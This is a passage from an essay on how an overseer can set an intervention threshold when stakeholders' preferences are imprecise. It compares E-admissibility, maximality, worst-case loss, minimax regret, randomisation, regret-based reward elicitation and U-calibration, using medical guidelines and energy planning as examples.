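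This breaks Negative Dominance, the principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) develops a rival theory that keeps this principle but gives up the independence axiom, on which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. For an overseer who handles many cases, the unanimous preference looks right because, over 100 rounds, the second policy leads to about 350 needless interventions and 100 missed harms, compared with 500 and 100 for the first. Negative Dominance is harder to dismiss for a decision that the overseer will make only once.

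### Three rules for choosing from a set

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one hypothesis in the set. Maximality permits an option unless a single alternative has a lower expected loss under every hypothesis. With only two options, the rules give the same result. Outside the threshold band, the overseer must choose the option that both hypotheses favour, and inside it, either option is permissible.

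"Permissible" here means only that the rule has not rejected an option. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives axioms for both rules and treats the remaining options as incomparable on the available information. An overseer who intervenes at 0.3 can therefore defend the decision as consistent with the stakeholders' preferences, but not as required by them.

The third rule, worst-case expected loss (or gamma-maximin), picks the option whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest. It nearly always gives an answer. The table shows the rule applied at p = 0.3, with C + M = 1, and includes a third option, slowing the process down. The loss from slowing down is 40% of C if no harm was coming and 40% of M if it was.

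| | Expected loss under A | Expected loss under B | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Do not intervene | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Slow down | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If slowing the process down is not an option, the worst-case rule leaves the process alone at 0.3 and intervenes above about 0.36, though that figure depends on the utility scale. If slowing down is an option, the rule chooses it. Maximality permits all three options. E-admissibility rules out slowing down, because intervening is best under A and leaving the process alone is best under B.

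That seems a poor reason to reject a sensible compromise, and it applies only if the set contains just A and B. If the set also includes the ratios in between, slowing down becomes E-admissible, because it is the best option when a missed harm is, say, twice as bad as a needless intervention. An overseer who uses E-admissibility therefore has to decide whether the stakeholders are undecided between two definite views or also open to the views in between.

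Maximality has the opposite fault. Suppose the loss from slowing down were 55% of C or M instead of 40%. Tossing a coin between the other two options would lose 50% of each on average, which is better under every hypothesis. Maximality would still permit slowing down unless someone listed the coin toss as an option.

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the rules on six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, although no probability in that range makes it the best bet. Troffaes also notes that the worst-case rule usually selects one option even in complete ignorance, whereas E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options as the set of possible probabilities shrinks. So someone who sees only that an overseer using the worst-case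 rule acted cannot tell how much the overseer knew.

The overseer can build the preference set from what stakeholders reject. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) do this for beliefs in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*. They start from a list of rejected options, keep every probability distribution consistent with the list, and reject a further option only if no remaining distribution makes it best. The method also works for tastes. Suppose stakeholders refuse to slow the process down at p = 0.3 but cannot say which of the other two options they would take. Their refusal rules out every threshold from 0.22 to 0.39, where slowing down is best or tied for best, but leaves both ends of the band unchanged.

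### Two thresholds in medical guidelines

Quanstrum and Hayward (2010), in *Lessons from the Mammography Wars*, propose something close to the threshold band for medicine. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a government panel, had recommended that routine breast screening start at 50 instead of 40, and that women in their forties decide individually with their doctors. Radiologists accused the panel of rationing care and ignoring the evidence.

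Quanstrum and Hayward reply that evidence can only describe how benefit and harm change with risk, and that where to put the threshold is "necessarily a value judgment". Among women in their forties, preventing one death from breast cancer over 11 years meant inviting more than 1,900 women to screening and causing about 2,000 false alarms. Among women in their sixties, it meant inviting fewer than 400 and causing about 400 false alarms over 13 years. Someone who would accept 1,000 false alarms to prevent one death would favour screening the older group but not the younger. The figures don't show that 1,000 is the right number.

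They therefore want guidelines to have at least two thresholds. Doctors should recommend the treatment above the upper threshold and recommend against it below the lower one. Between the two, doctors should follow the patient's own preferences, including her emotional response to the risk. They also want independent generalists to review the evidence before anyone argues about thresholds, partly because specialists gain when more people receive their services.

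Their grey area differs somewhat from the threshold band. It covers cases where the net benefit is small or uncertain, so some of the doubt is about facts. It also covers differences between patients, each of whom may have definite preferences. A doctor can resolve doubt about what a patient prefers by asking her, but if she is undecided, she will still be in the band after the conversation.

Guidelines with several risk bands already existed, but few were based on weighing preferences. In *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations*, Yu, Vollenweider and colleagues (2013) found 20 guidelines on common chronic diseases that used a risk calculator to decide on treatment. Only one weighed benefit against harm quantitatively, and three reported considering patients' preferences. One prominent cholesterol guideline divided people at a 10% and a 20% ten-year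 risk of heart disease, but the reviewers could not establish how its panel had chosen those numbers. The presence of two thresholds in a guideline therefore does not show that its panel considered what range of preferences they represent.

### When the forecast is imprecise too

If the overseer has only a range for the forecast p, as well as for the threshold t, the undecided zone grows. The overseer is then required to intervene only if the lowest p is above the highest t, and to leave the process alone only if the highest p is below the lowest t. If p ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and t from 0.1 to 0.5, neither condition holds.

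This test combines every forecast with every preference hypothesis, including combinations that make no sense. Suppose p has a range because it is unclear which injuries stakeholders count as harm. Under hypothesis A they count only permanent injuries, which have a probability of 0.2 and are nine times as bad as a needless shutdown. Under hypothesis B they count all injuries, which have a probability of 0.6 and are on average about as bad as a shutdown.

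| | p | Threshold | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, permanent injuries only | 0.2 | 0.1 | Intervene |
| B, all injuries | 0.6 | 0.5 | Intervene |

Both accounts favour intervention, so the overseer isn't undecided. The only combination that favours leaving the process alone is B's threshold with A's forecast, which would mean counting all injuries when judging severity but only permanent ones when judging likelihood. Keeping each threshold with its own forecast can only remove such combinations, so the undecided zone either shrinks or stays the same.

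The theory of incomplete preferences gives another reason to store pairs. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) explains that splitting a set of expected utilities into separate beliefs and tastes requires extra axioms of "state independence", under which, roughly, an outcome is equally good whichever state of the world produces it. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that, without completeness, even an axiom of this kind separates probability from utility only weakly. An overseer who asks one team for a range of forecasts and another for a range of values therefore assumes a separation that the stakeholders' preferences may not support.

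### Choosing inside the band

At p = 0.3, the overseer still has to choose whether to intervene, and one solution is to set a default. If the overseer leaves the process alone unless intervention is required, the working threshold is 0.5 and every decision matches that of an overseer who is certain of B. If the default is to intervene, the working threshold is 0.1, as if the overseer were certain of A. Either default may have a good reason behind it, such as a law that puts the burden of proof on whoever interferes, but that reason has to come from outside the preference set.

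The overseer could instead defer to the stakeholders or their representative, which helps if they can settle the trade-off once they face a real case. A third possibility is to add further criteria, such as the two in Levi's full theory. Under these, a person first keeps the E-admissible options that best preserve the others, and then chooses the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The first criterion favours actions that the overseer can undo, such as pausing a production line or postponing an operation that could not be reversed.

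When both actions are equally reversible, the choice depends on the last step of Levi's criterion, which compares their worst outcomes. If a timely intervention prevents all the harm, the worst outcome of intervening is a needless intervention under B, with a loss of 0.5. The worst outcome of not intervening is a missed harm under A, with a loss of 0.9. Levi's criterion therefore favours intervening, while the worst-case rule, which takes account of how likely each outcome is, favours leaving the process alone. Minimising the largest regret gives a tie. Caution alone therefore does not determine whether to intervene, since two cautious criteria favour opposite actions.

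*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) raises a more general problem for tie-breakers, in the context of beliefs. Suppose someone's evidence supports only a range of probabilities from 10% to 80%, and they follow a rule of betting as if the probability were the midpoint. They would then value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is odd that it should support a price of exactly $45. Similarly, an overseer who always uses the middle of the band has a threshold of exactly 0.3, despite refusing to attribute an exact threshold to the stakeholders.

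I think an overseer can break ties without making a claim about what stakeholders value. A hospital can adopt a default threshold because it is easy to audit, and can tell patients that their preferences left the choice open. If the hospital instead reported a threshold of 0.3 as though those preferences had determined it, the record would no longer show that the choice was open.

### Permitted choices that add up to a loss

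Elga's main argument uses two bets, offered one after the other, on some claim such as rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility allows a person whose probability for the claim runs from 10% to 80% to turn down the first bet and then the second. Someone who does this gains nothing, despite knowing in advance that both bets would be offered. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

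The same argument applies to values. Suppose the overseer faces 100 cases with a forecast of 0.2, followed by 100 with a forecast of 0.4. Both forecasts are inside the band, so the overseer may intervene in the first batch and leave the second alone. The expected results are as follows.

| | Needless interventions | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at 0.2, not at 0.4 | 80 | 40 |
| Intervene at 0.4, not at 0.2 | 60 | 20 |

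The first policy leads to 20 more needless interventions and 20 more missed harms. It is worse under A, B and any other hypothesis on which both errors are bad, even though each half was permissible.

One reply is that the overseer should remember past choices. Intervening at 0.2 makes sense only if the threshold is 0.2 or lower, so the overseer should drop every hypothesis with a higher threshold and then intervene at 0.4 as well. Elga rejects the same approach for beliefs because it would make people more confident of rain after they put on a raincoat. His objection is weaker for values, because a committee that settles a trade-off in one case can reasonably treat it as a precedent even if it has learned nothing new. But the precedent binds only the committee and isn't evidence of what the stakeholders prefer. It also depends on the order of the cases. If the committee had started by not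 intervening in a case at 0.4, it would have committed itself to a threshold of at least 0.4.

The overseer could also choose one threshold from the band before the first case and keep to it. No fixed threshold leads to intervention at 0.2 but not at 0.4. Elga objects to such plans using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When someone offers her the second bet, its consequences are the same whether or not she has already turned down the first, so he sees no reason for her earlier plan to matter. He acknowledges that some theorists disagree, arguing that people who keep their plans do better overall.

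Overseers usually have reasons that Sally lacks. Stakeholders may have relied on an announced threshold, or may care about equal treatment of similar cases, and a program with a fixed threshold has no opportunity to reconsider. Elga also allows that more than one exact probability may be reasonable on the same evidence. Applied to values, his conclusion would let the overseer adopt any threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, as long as they use the same one in every case. His argument therefore counts much more against deciding each case in the band afresh than against admitting that the stakeholders have no exact threshold.

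The worst-case rule can also avoid the problem when people anticipate their own later choices. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that someone who follows the rule this way will take both bets, because they can see that accepting the first will lead them to accept the second, for a certain gain of $5. But the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be undesirable in an overseer.

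None of this is an argument against Quanstrum and Hayward's grey area when the cases involve different people. Suppose a patient with a risk of 0.2 holds A and chooses treatment, while a patient with a risk of 0.4 holds B and declines it. The totals look like those of the bad policy in the table. But with C set to 1 for each patient, the first patient's expected loss is 0.8 with treatment and 1.8 without it, while the second patient's is 0.6 with treatment and 0.4 without it. Swapping their decisions would make both worse off.

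## Minimising the largest regret

An overseer who wants to use one threshold throughout still has to pick it from the band. Minimax regret is a way to do this without weighting the preference hypotheses. An option's regret under a hypothesis is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best option under that hypothesis. The overseer finds each option's largest regret across the preference set, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

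With C + M = 1, C equals the threshold t and M equals 1 − t. The expected loss is then (1 − p)t for intervening and p(1 − t) for leaving the process alone. The first minus the second is

(1 − p)t − p(1 − t) = t − p.

The regret from a wrong choice is therefore the distance between the forecast and the threshold. Intervening does worst under hypothesis B, with a regret of 0.5 − p, and not intervening does worst under A, with a regret of p − 0.1. These are equal at p = 0.30, the midpoint of the band, so the overseer should intervene above 0.30 and leave the process alone below it. (As with averaging, the result depends on the utility scale.)

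The largest regret is also a guaranteed limit on how much better the other option could have been, whichever hypothesis is true. An overseer who intervenes at a forecast of 0.45 knows that this limit is 0.05. The limit is highest at a forecast of 0.30, where it reaches 0.20.

### Why regret and not worst-case loss

The worst-case rule from the previous section also needs no weights, but losses that the overseer cannot affect can change its result. Suppose stakeholders who hold A also mind the noise from a factory, which adds 0.5 to their loss whatever the overseer does. At p = 0.3, the losses under A rise to 0.57 for intervening and 0.77 for not intervening, while those under B stay at 0.35 and 0.15. An overseer using the worst-case rule would now intervene at 0.3, and at any other forecast above 0.1, as if certain of A. If the noise bothered only stakeholders who hold B, the overseer would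 not intervene at 0.3. The regrets are 0.20 in every version, because the noise adds equally to both options and cancels out.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in energy planning. If British homes switch to hydrogen heating, the new infrastructure will be expensive however much generating capacity planners build. A planner who looked only at the highest total cost might choose capacity to suit that scenario, even if capacity made almost no difference to its cost. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. The lowest average possible for a planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely was 0.325.

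This advantage matters even more for preferences than for money. A cost of zero means the same thing in every energy scenario, but a preference hypothesis has no natural zero because it only describes how much worse one outcome is than another. Comparing regret across hypotheses requires a common unit, and comparing worst-case loss also requires a common zero.

### A Bayesian at the midpoint

The economist Charles Manski has long recommended minimax regret for public policy. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) considers a planner who wants to maximise average welfare, with each person's welfare measured from 0 to 1. The planner knows how well off people are under the status quo, and everyone has voted on a proposed replacement. The votes show which policy each person prefers but not by how much. A supporter's welfare might rise slightly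 or reach 1 under the proposal, and an opponent's might fall slightly or reach 0.

Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.6 and 55% vote for the proposal. Average welfare under the proposal could then be as low as 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 or as high as 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82. The largest possible regret is 0.22 from keeping the status quo and 0.27 from switching, so the planner should keep the status quo, even though most people voted for the proposal. A Bayesian who expects average welfare under the proposal to be the midpoint of the range, 0.575, would also keep it. Manski proves that the two always agree, and that both adopt the proposal exactly when its vote share exceeds welfare under the status quo.

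The worst-case rule would never lead to a change, even if 99% voted for one, because the lowest possible welfare under the proposal is always below welfare under the status quo. Leonard Savage, who introduced minimax regret in 1951, objected to this kind of result. Lecture slides from CeMMAP, a British centre for econometrics, quote him calling the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" because it can leave people acting as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they have.

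The overseer's case works the same way. On this scale, a Bayesian's threshold is the weighted average of the thresholds in the preference set. Any Bayesian whose average is 0.30, such as one with equal weights on A and B, therefore makes the same decisions as an overseer using minimax regret.

The Bayesian and minimax-regret thresholds start to differ once the overseer learns something about the weights. Suppose a survey makes A 95% likely without ruling out B. The Bayesian threshold falls to 0.12, while the minimax-regret threshold stays at 0.30. At a forecast of 0.2, an overseer using minimax regret would still leave the process alone. This is hard to defend, because it accepts a 95% chance of a regret of 0.1 to avoid a 5% chance of a regret of 0.3. An overseer who only roughly trusts the survey could instead put the probability of A between 0.9 and 1, average each option's regret over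 A and B, and choose the option whose largest average across that range is smallest. This gives a threshold of about 0.14.

Minimax regret therefore makes most sense when the overseer cannot say which hypotheses are more likely. Even then, the result depends heavily on which hypotheses are included. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision consists of n adjustable numbers, and regret varies smoothly enough as they change, then at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. The chance of intervening is one number, so the two hypotheses at the ends of the band determine it. An overseer could add fifty hypotheses between A and B without moving the threshold, but adding one whose own threshold is 0.02 would lower it to 0.26. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

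### Tossing a coin and splitting cases

The overseer can reduce the largest regret further by leaving the decision partly to chance. If the overseer intervenes with probability q, the average regret is (1 − q)(p − 0.1) under A and q(0.5 − p) under B. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

q = (p − 0.1)/0.4.

| Forecast p | Chance of intervening | Largest regret with the coin | Largest regret without it |
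|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.075 | 0.10 |

*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) derives the general formula for medical and social decisions where the data give only a range for a treatment's benefit. If treating someone could do up to u of good or up to l of harm, the probability of treatment should be u/(u + l). In the example, u is p − 0.1 and l is 0.5 − p.

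A planner with many similar cases can intervene in a share of them instead of randomising each decision. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a formula for the shares that matches Cui's probabilities. Splitting the cases means making both kinds of mistake on a smaller scale, whereas treating them all the same way rules out one kind but risks making the other in every case. With 100 cases at a forecast of 0.3, the overseer would intervene in 50.

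The formula is more convincing as a way to split 100 cases than as a way to decide a single case by coin toss. In a single case, the coin halves the regret only on average over the toss. Once it has landed, the overseer has either intervened or not, and the regret could still be 0.20. When 100 cases are split, the total regret is 10 instead of a possible 20, whichever hypothesis is true.

Whether splitting is acceptable depends on whom the cases affect. Cui notes that people with identical characteristics can receive different recommendations. No one is treated worse than anyone else if the cases are shipments from one factory and the same stakeholders bear all the consequences. But if the cases are 100 patients, half of them go untreated for reasons unrelated to their health or wishes. A doctor who can ask each patient what they want can do better by following their answers than by splitting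 the group or tossing a coin.

Splitting can also show the planner which treatment works better, which helps when the doubt is about facts. Here the doubt is about values, so even knowing the outcomes of all 100 cases would not settle it.

A compromise option can reduce the largest regret, as tossing a coin does. Slowing the process down, which the previous section gave 40% of each loss, has a regret of 0.07 under A and 0.05 under B at p = 0.3. Its largest regret is lower than the coin's, and the overseer can treat every case alike.

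A less obvious fault of the coin is that, when forecasts differ, the overseer may intervene in some lower-forecast cases while leaving some higher-forecast ones alone. If 100 cases have a forecast of 0.2 and another 100 have a forecast of 0.4, an overseer using the formula separately in each group would intervene in 25 of the first and 75 of the second. With a fixed threshold of 0.30, the overseer would still intervene in 100 cases, but all of them would be in the second group.

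| | Needless interventions | Missed harms | Total regret under A | Total regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to each group | 65 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.30 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The fixed threshold leads to fewer errors of both kinds. Applying the formula group by group protects against the possibility that A is true in one group and B in the other, which cannot happen if the same stakeholders are behind all 200 cases. The overseer should therefore minimise the largest regret over the whole caseload, which in this example means using the threshold of 0.30 without tossing a coin.

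A similar gap can open up when new evidence arrives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that someone who adopts a minimax-regret rule before seeing the data may want to abandon it afterwards. The weaker test from the first section, which flags 60% of harmful cases and clears 70% of harmless ones, illustrates this. Starting from p = 0.3, an overseer who plans in advance would always intervene after a flag and would intervene 18% of the time after a clear result. An overseer who waited for the result and then used the formula would intervene 90% of the time after a flag and 24% after a clear result. Judged before the test, the largest regret is 0.048 for the overseer who plans in advance and 0.058 for the one who waits.

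Lim and Park trace the problem to the beliefs that would justify such a rule. A minimax-regret choice is also the best choice for a Bayesian with a particular prior, but that prior depends on the decision. In the running example, tossing the recommended coin makes sense for a Bayesian who gives A a weight of 0.75 when the forecast is 0.2, and 0.25 when it is 0.4. The probability of harm is not evidence about what stakeholders value, so a consistent Bayesian would not change the weights with the forecast. They suggest asking, once the data are available, whether it would be reasonable to act on the implied beliefs.

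### Sequential decisions with uncertain rewards

Many overseers make a series of decisions in which stopping a process today changes the choices available tomorrow. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends minimax regret to this setting. A Markov decision process models a system that moves between states, partly by chance and partly because of someone's actions. Each action in each state earns a reward, and a policy specifies what to do in every state. Regan and Boutilier assume that the user knows how the system moves but can give only upper and lower bounds on each reward.

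They describe a policy by f, a list of how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. If r is the list of rewards, the policy's value is r·f, each reward multiplied by its frequency and added up. The definitions are the same as before, with values in place of losses:

regret of f under r = (highest r·g for any policy g) − r·f

maximum regret of f = the highest such regret for any r within the bounds.

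The best policy is the one with the lowest maximum regret. A computer cannot check every combination of rewards and rival policies, so Regan and Boutilier split the search into two problems that the computer solves in turn. The "master problem" finds the best policy against a short list of threats, each made up of a set of rewards and a rival policy that does well under them. The "subproblem" takes that policy and searches all possible threats for the one that causes it the most regret. If that regret is no higher than the policy's maximum regret against the list, the search is over. Otherwise, the computer adds the new threat to the list and starts again.

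The running example at p = 0.3 takes three rounds. The list starts out empty, so all policies tie, and the master problem picks leaving the process alone. The subproblem then finds hypothesis A, under which intervening would have been better by 0.20. With A on the list, the master problem picks intervention, and the subproblem finds hypothesis B, under which the regret is also 0.20. With both hypotheses on the list, the best policy is to choose between the two actions by a fair coin toss, which has a regret of 0.10. The subproblem finds no hypothesis with a larger regret, so the search stops.

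Planners usually solve sequential problems one step at a time, working backwards from the end. Regan and Boutilier avoid this method when minimising regret because it would let the adversary pick different rewards at each step. The master problem and subproblem instead use a single set of rewards for the whole sequence. The same precaution favoured one threshold for all 200 cases above.

The master problem is quick to solve, but the subproblem has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action, so it becomes slow as the number of states grows. Regan and Boutilier therefore also tried a faster version that lets those variables take fractional values. This search may stop before reaching the exact answer, but in their tests the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average.

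The calculation also shows which rewards are worth asking about. Each query asks whether one reward is above a certain number, set halfway between its current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. Users can answer by comparing the outcome with a gamble between a better and a worse one, so they never have to put a number on it. The next query can be about the reward with the widest interval, but Regan and Boutilier prefer to first multiply each width by how often the current policy, or the rival policy from the subproblem, leads to that reward. Learning more about a reward that neither policy leads to cannot reduce the maximum regret, however uncertain that reward is.

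They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered the queries using a hidden set of true rewards. Maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, which means the program had found a policy it could prove was optimal. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 queries, and needed the rest to prove it.

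At the end, 67.8% of the initial uncertainty about rewards remained, measured by the total length of the intervals. Always asking about the widest interval left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. The better method asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few of them. Except at the very beginning, it also achieved better worst-case value than programs that chose policies by that measure, because its questions were more informative.

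The second experiment allocated computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action combinations. Maximum regret was almost zero after 200 queries, and the program had queried only 12% of the combinations on average. When the program chose queries the same way but based its policies on worst-case value, it queried about 68%. Reducing queries matters here because a server can compute the value of an allocation only through heavy optimisation and simulation.

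Both experiments assume that every answer is correct, and Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to later work. Their results are good evidence that an overseer can act well while knowing little about most of what stakeholders value, but they don't show that real stakeholders could answer a hundred such questions reliably.

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, try to make the questions easier to answer. They study choices between products with many features, and cite research that people can meaningfully compare only about five or six features at a time. Most of their queries therefore cover only a few features, with related features fixed at a familiar reference level. A few queries cover complete products, and these put the separate answers on a common scale.

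### When an unchosen option changes the decision

The main objection to minimax regret is that an option the overseer doesn't choose can change which of the others is best. At p = 0.32, intervening has a largest regret of 0.18 and not intervening has 0.22, so the overseer should intervene. Suppose someone proposes a third option, leaving the process alone but compensating anyone it harms. Stakeholders who hold B think money makes up for most of the harm, so their expected loss is 0.05. Stakeholders who hold A think it makes up for almost nothing and object to the expense, so their expected loss is 0.30.

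| | Loss under A | Loss under B | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0.068 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Do not intervene | 0.288 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Compensate | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.232 | 0 | 0.232 |

The overseer should now leave the process alone, without compensation. Adding the compensation option increases the regret from intervening, because stakeholders who hold B could have had a loss of only 0.05. Yet whatever weights a Bayesian puts on A and B, either intervention or compensation is better than leaving the process alone. If the overseer can choose at random, the rule no longer recommends leaving the process alone and instead randomises between intervention and compensation. But adding compensation still lowers the chance of intervention from 55% to 44%.

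Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is the single cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can always design a further option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. They worry that a company bidding for public contracts could submit a project with no hope of winning in order to help another. As of 2020, National Grid used minimax regret to help choose each year which improvements to Britain's electricity network to begin. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples with three projects, the planner chooses only the second if all three are available, but the first and second if the third is withdrawn. The rule can also produce cycles when the planner compares options in pairs, so that y beats x, z beats y and x beats z.

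Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, any rule based on regret that avoids such reversals gives the same choices as minimising expected cost with some fixed set of probabilities. A planner who refuses to use probabilities therefore cannot use a regret-based rule without risking reversals when options are added.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats the objection as a reason to reject minimax regret, using four axioms from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. The same axioms rule out giving every possibility equal probability, so a critic who relies on them cannot recommend equal weights on A and B instead. Under some further assumptions, the axioms allow only rules that depend solely on each option's best and worst outcomes.

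Other axioms favour minimax regret. According to Anderson and Zachary, Jörg Stoye gave eight that together imply it, two of which limit the effect of added options:

- If the outcome of each option is the same in every scenario, adding another option cannot change the choice, unless the overseer chooses the new one.
- The same is true if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

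The second axiom explains the reversal. An added option matters only if it improves on the best loss possible under some hypothesis. If compensation had led to a loss of 0.20 under B, adding it would have changed nothing, because not intervening already achieved 0.16. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats sensitivity to added options as the sign that someone perceives ambiguity, meaning that they do not act on definite probabilities.

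Minimax regret satisfies the independence axiom from the previous section, as long as the overseer mixes every option on the list with the same extra option. The worst-case rule violates that axiom, although adding options doesn't change how it ranks the existing ones. A Bayesian can have both properties, but only by supplying weights. Minimax regret also assumes Symmetry, an axiom that *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) lists among the conditions that characterise the rule. Roughly, Symmetry requires the overseer to treat no hypothesis as likelier than another, so an overseer whose survey makes A 95% likely should reject it.

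Manski defends the rule more directly in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008). He argues for "respect for actuality", the principle that advice should help people do well in the choice they actually face, regardless of how they would have chosen from some other list of options. The statistician Herman Chernoff had objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest. Manski replies that Chernoff was only reporting an intuition and never showed that minimax regret makes anyone worse off. When there are no probabilities to go on, Manski thinks the only demand everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options.

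The demand that a rule not be dominated can be very weak. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies treatment decisions where even unlimited data would not show which treatment is better, and proves that no decision rule is dominated in such problems. The reply also assumes that the list of options is given. If a bidder or a department can add options to change the result, the overseer should settle the list before applying the rule.

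The rule can also make people worse off when the options vary from case to case. Suppose an overseer has 100 cases at a forecast of 0.31, where compensation is impossible, and 100 at 0.33, where it is available on the terms above. If the overseer applies minimax regret to each case separately, they would intervene in the first group and leave the second alone. The expected result is 69 needless interventions and 33 missed harms. Intervening only in the second group would reduce these to 67 and 31, which is better under A, B and any other hypothesis on which both errors are bad.

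Manski can answer this, since he accepts that someone facing a series of choices should consider the whole series. The overseer would then compare policies for all 200 cases together. Among policies that don't use a coin toss, intervening in the first group and compensating in the second minimises the largest total regret, at 23.3, compared with 30.5 for deciding each case separately.

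## Setting the threshold by a target failure rate

Averaging, imprecise preferences and minimax regret all start from a list of what stakeholders might want. Some machine-learning researchers try to avoid needing this list. One approach is to issue forecasts good enough for anyone to use, whatever their threshold, and leave the decisions to the users. Another is to agree with stakeholders on a target failure rate, the long-run rate of bad outcomes they will tolerate, and adjust the overseer's caution to keep the actual rate within that target. Neither approach appears to need a ratio of M to C.

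### Forecasts for users with unknown preferences

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster who repeatedly gives the probability of some event, such as rain, to users whose utilities the forecaster doesn't know. A common way to judge such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (x − p)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

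Forecasts with a good Brier score can still serve some users badly. In Kleinberg and colleagues' counterexample, the event happens half the time, and the forecaster always predicts 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. The table applies this example to harm and intervention, with C + M = 1.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average loss under A | Average loss under B |
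|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0 or 1, right 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Stakeholders who hold A do better with the forecaster who has the worse score. That forecaster announces 0.5 every time, so they always intervene. Half of these interventions are needless, but a needless intervention loses them little. With the other forecaster, they ignore every case announced as 0, and a fifth of those cases end in harm. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem, but calibration does. If the other forecaster had said 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, stakeholders who hold A would have intervened every time and lost only 0.05.

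A user's regret is their total loss from acting on the forecasts minus their total loss from acting on the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user whose utilities lie between −1 and 1. If this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, then in the long run no user does noticeably worse per decision than by relying on the base rate. There are infinitely many possible users, but checking those with two options and a single threshold gives the error to within a factor of two.

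Ordinary calibration guarantees a low U-calibration error but is stricter than users need. Suppose a forecaster moves each forecast of 0.5 by a tiny amount in the right direction and never uses the same number twice. Each number then applies to only one case, where the event happened either 0% or 100% of the time, so the measured calibration error is huge even though no user is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues use this looser requirement to build a forecasting algorithm whose expected U-calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than √T. Ordinary calibration error must grow at least as fast as T to the power 0.528 in the worst case.

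However, the benchmark is weak. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has a U-calibration error of zero, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The algorithm also learns from every outcome, whereas after intervening, an overseer often cannot find out whether harm would otherwise have followed.

More importantly, users have to know their own thresholds. That is reasonable when each person decides whether to carry an umbrella. In the running example, though, one decision affects everybody, and A and B would still disagree even if the forecast of 0.3 were perfect.

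### Acting on forecasts that may be wrong

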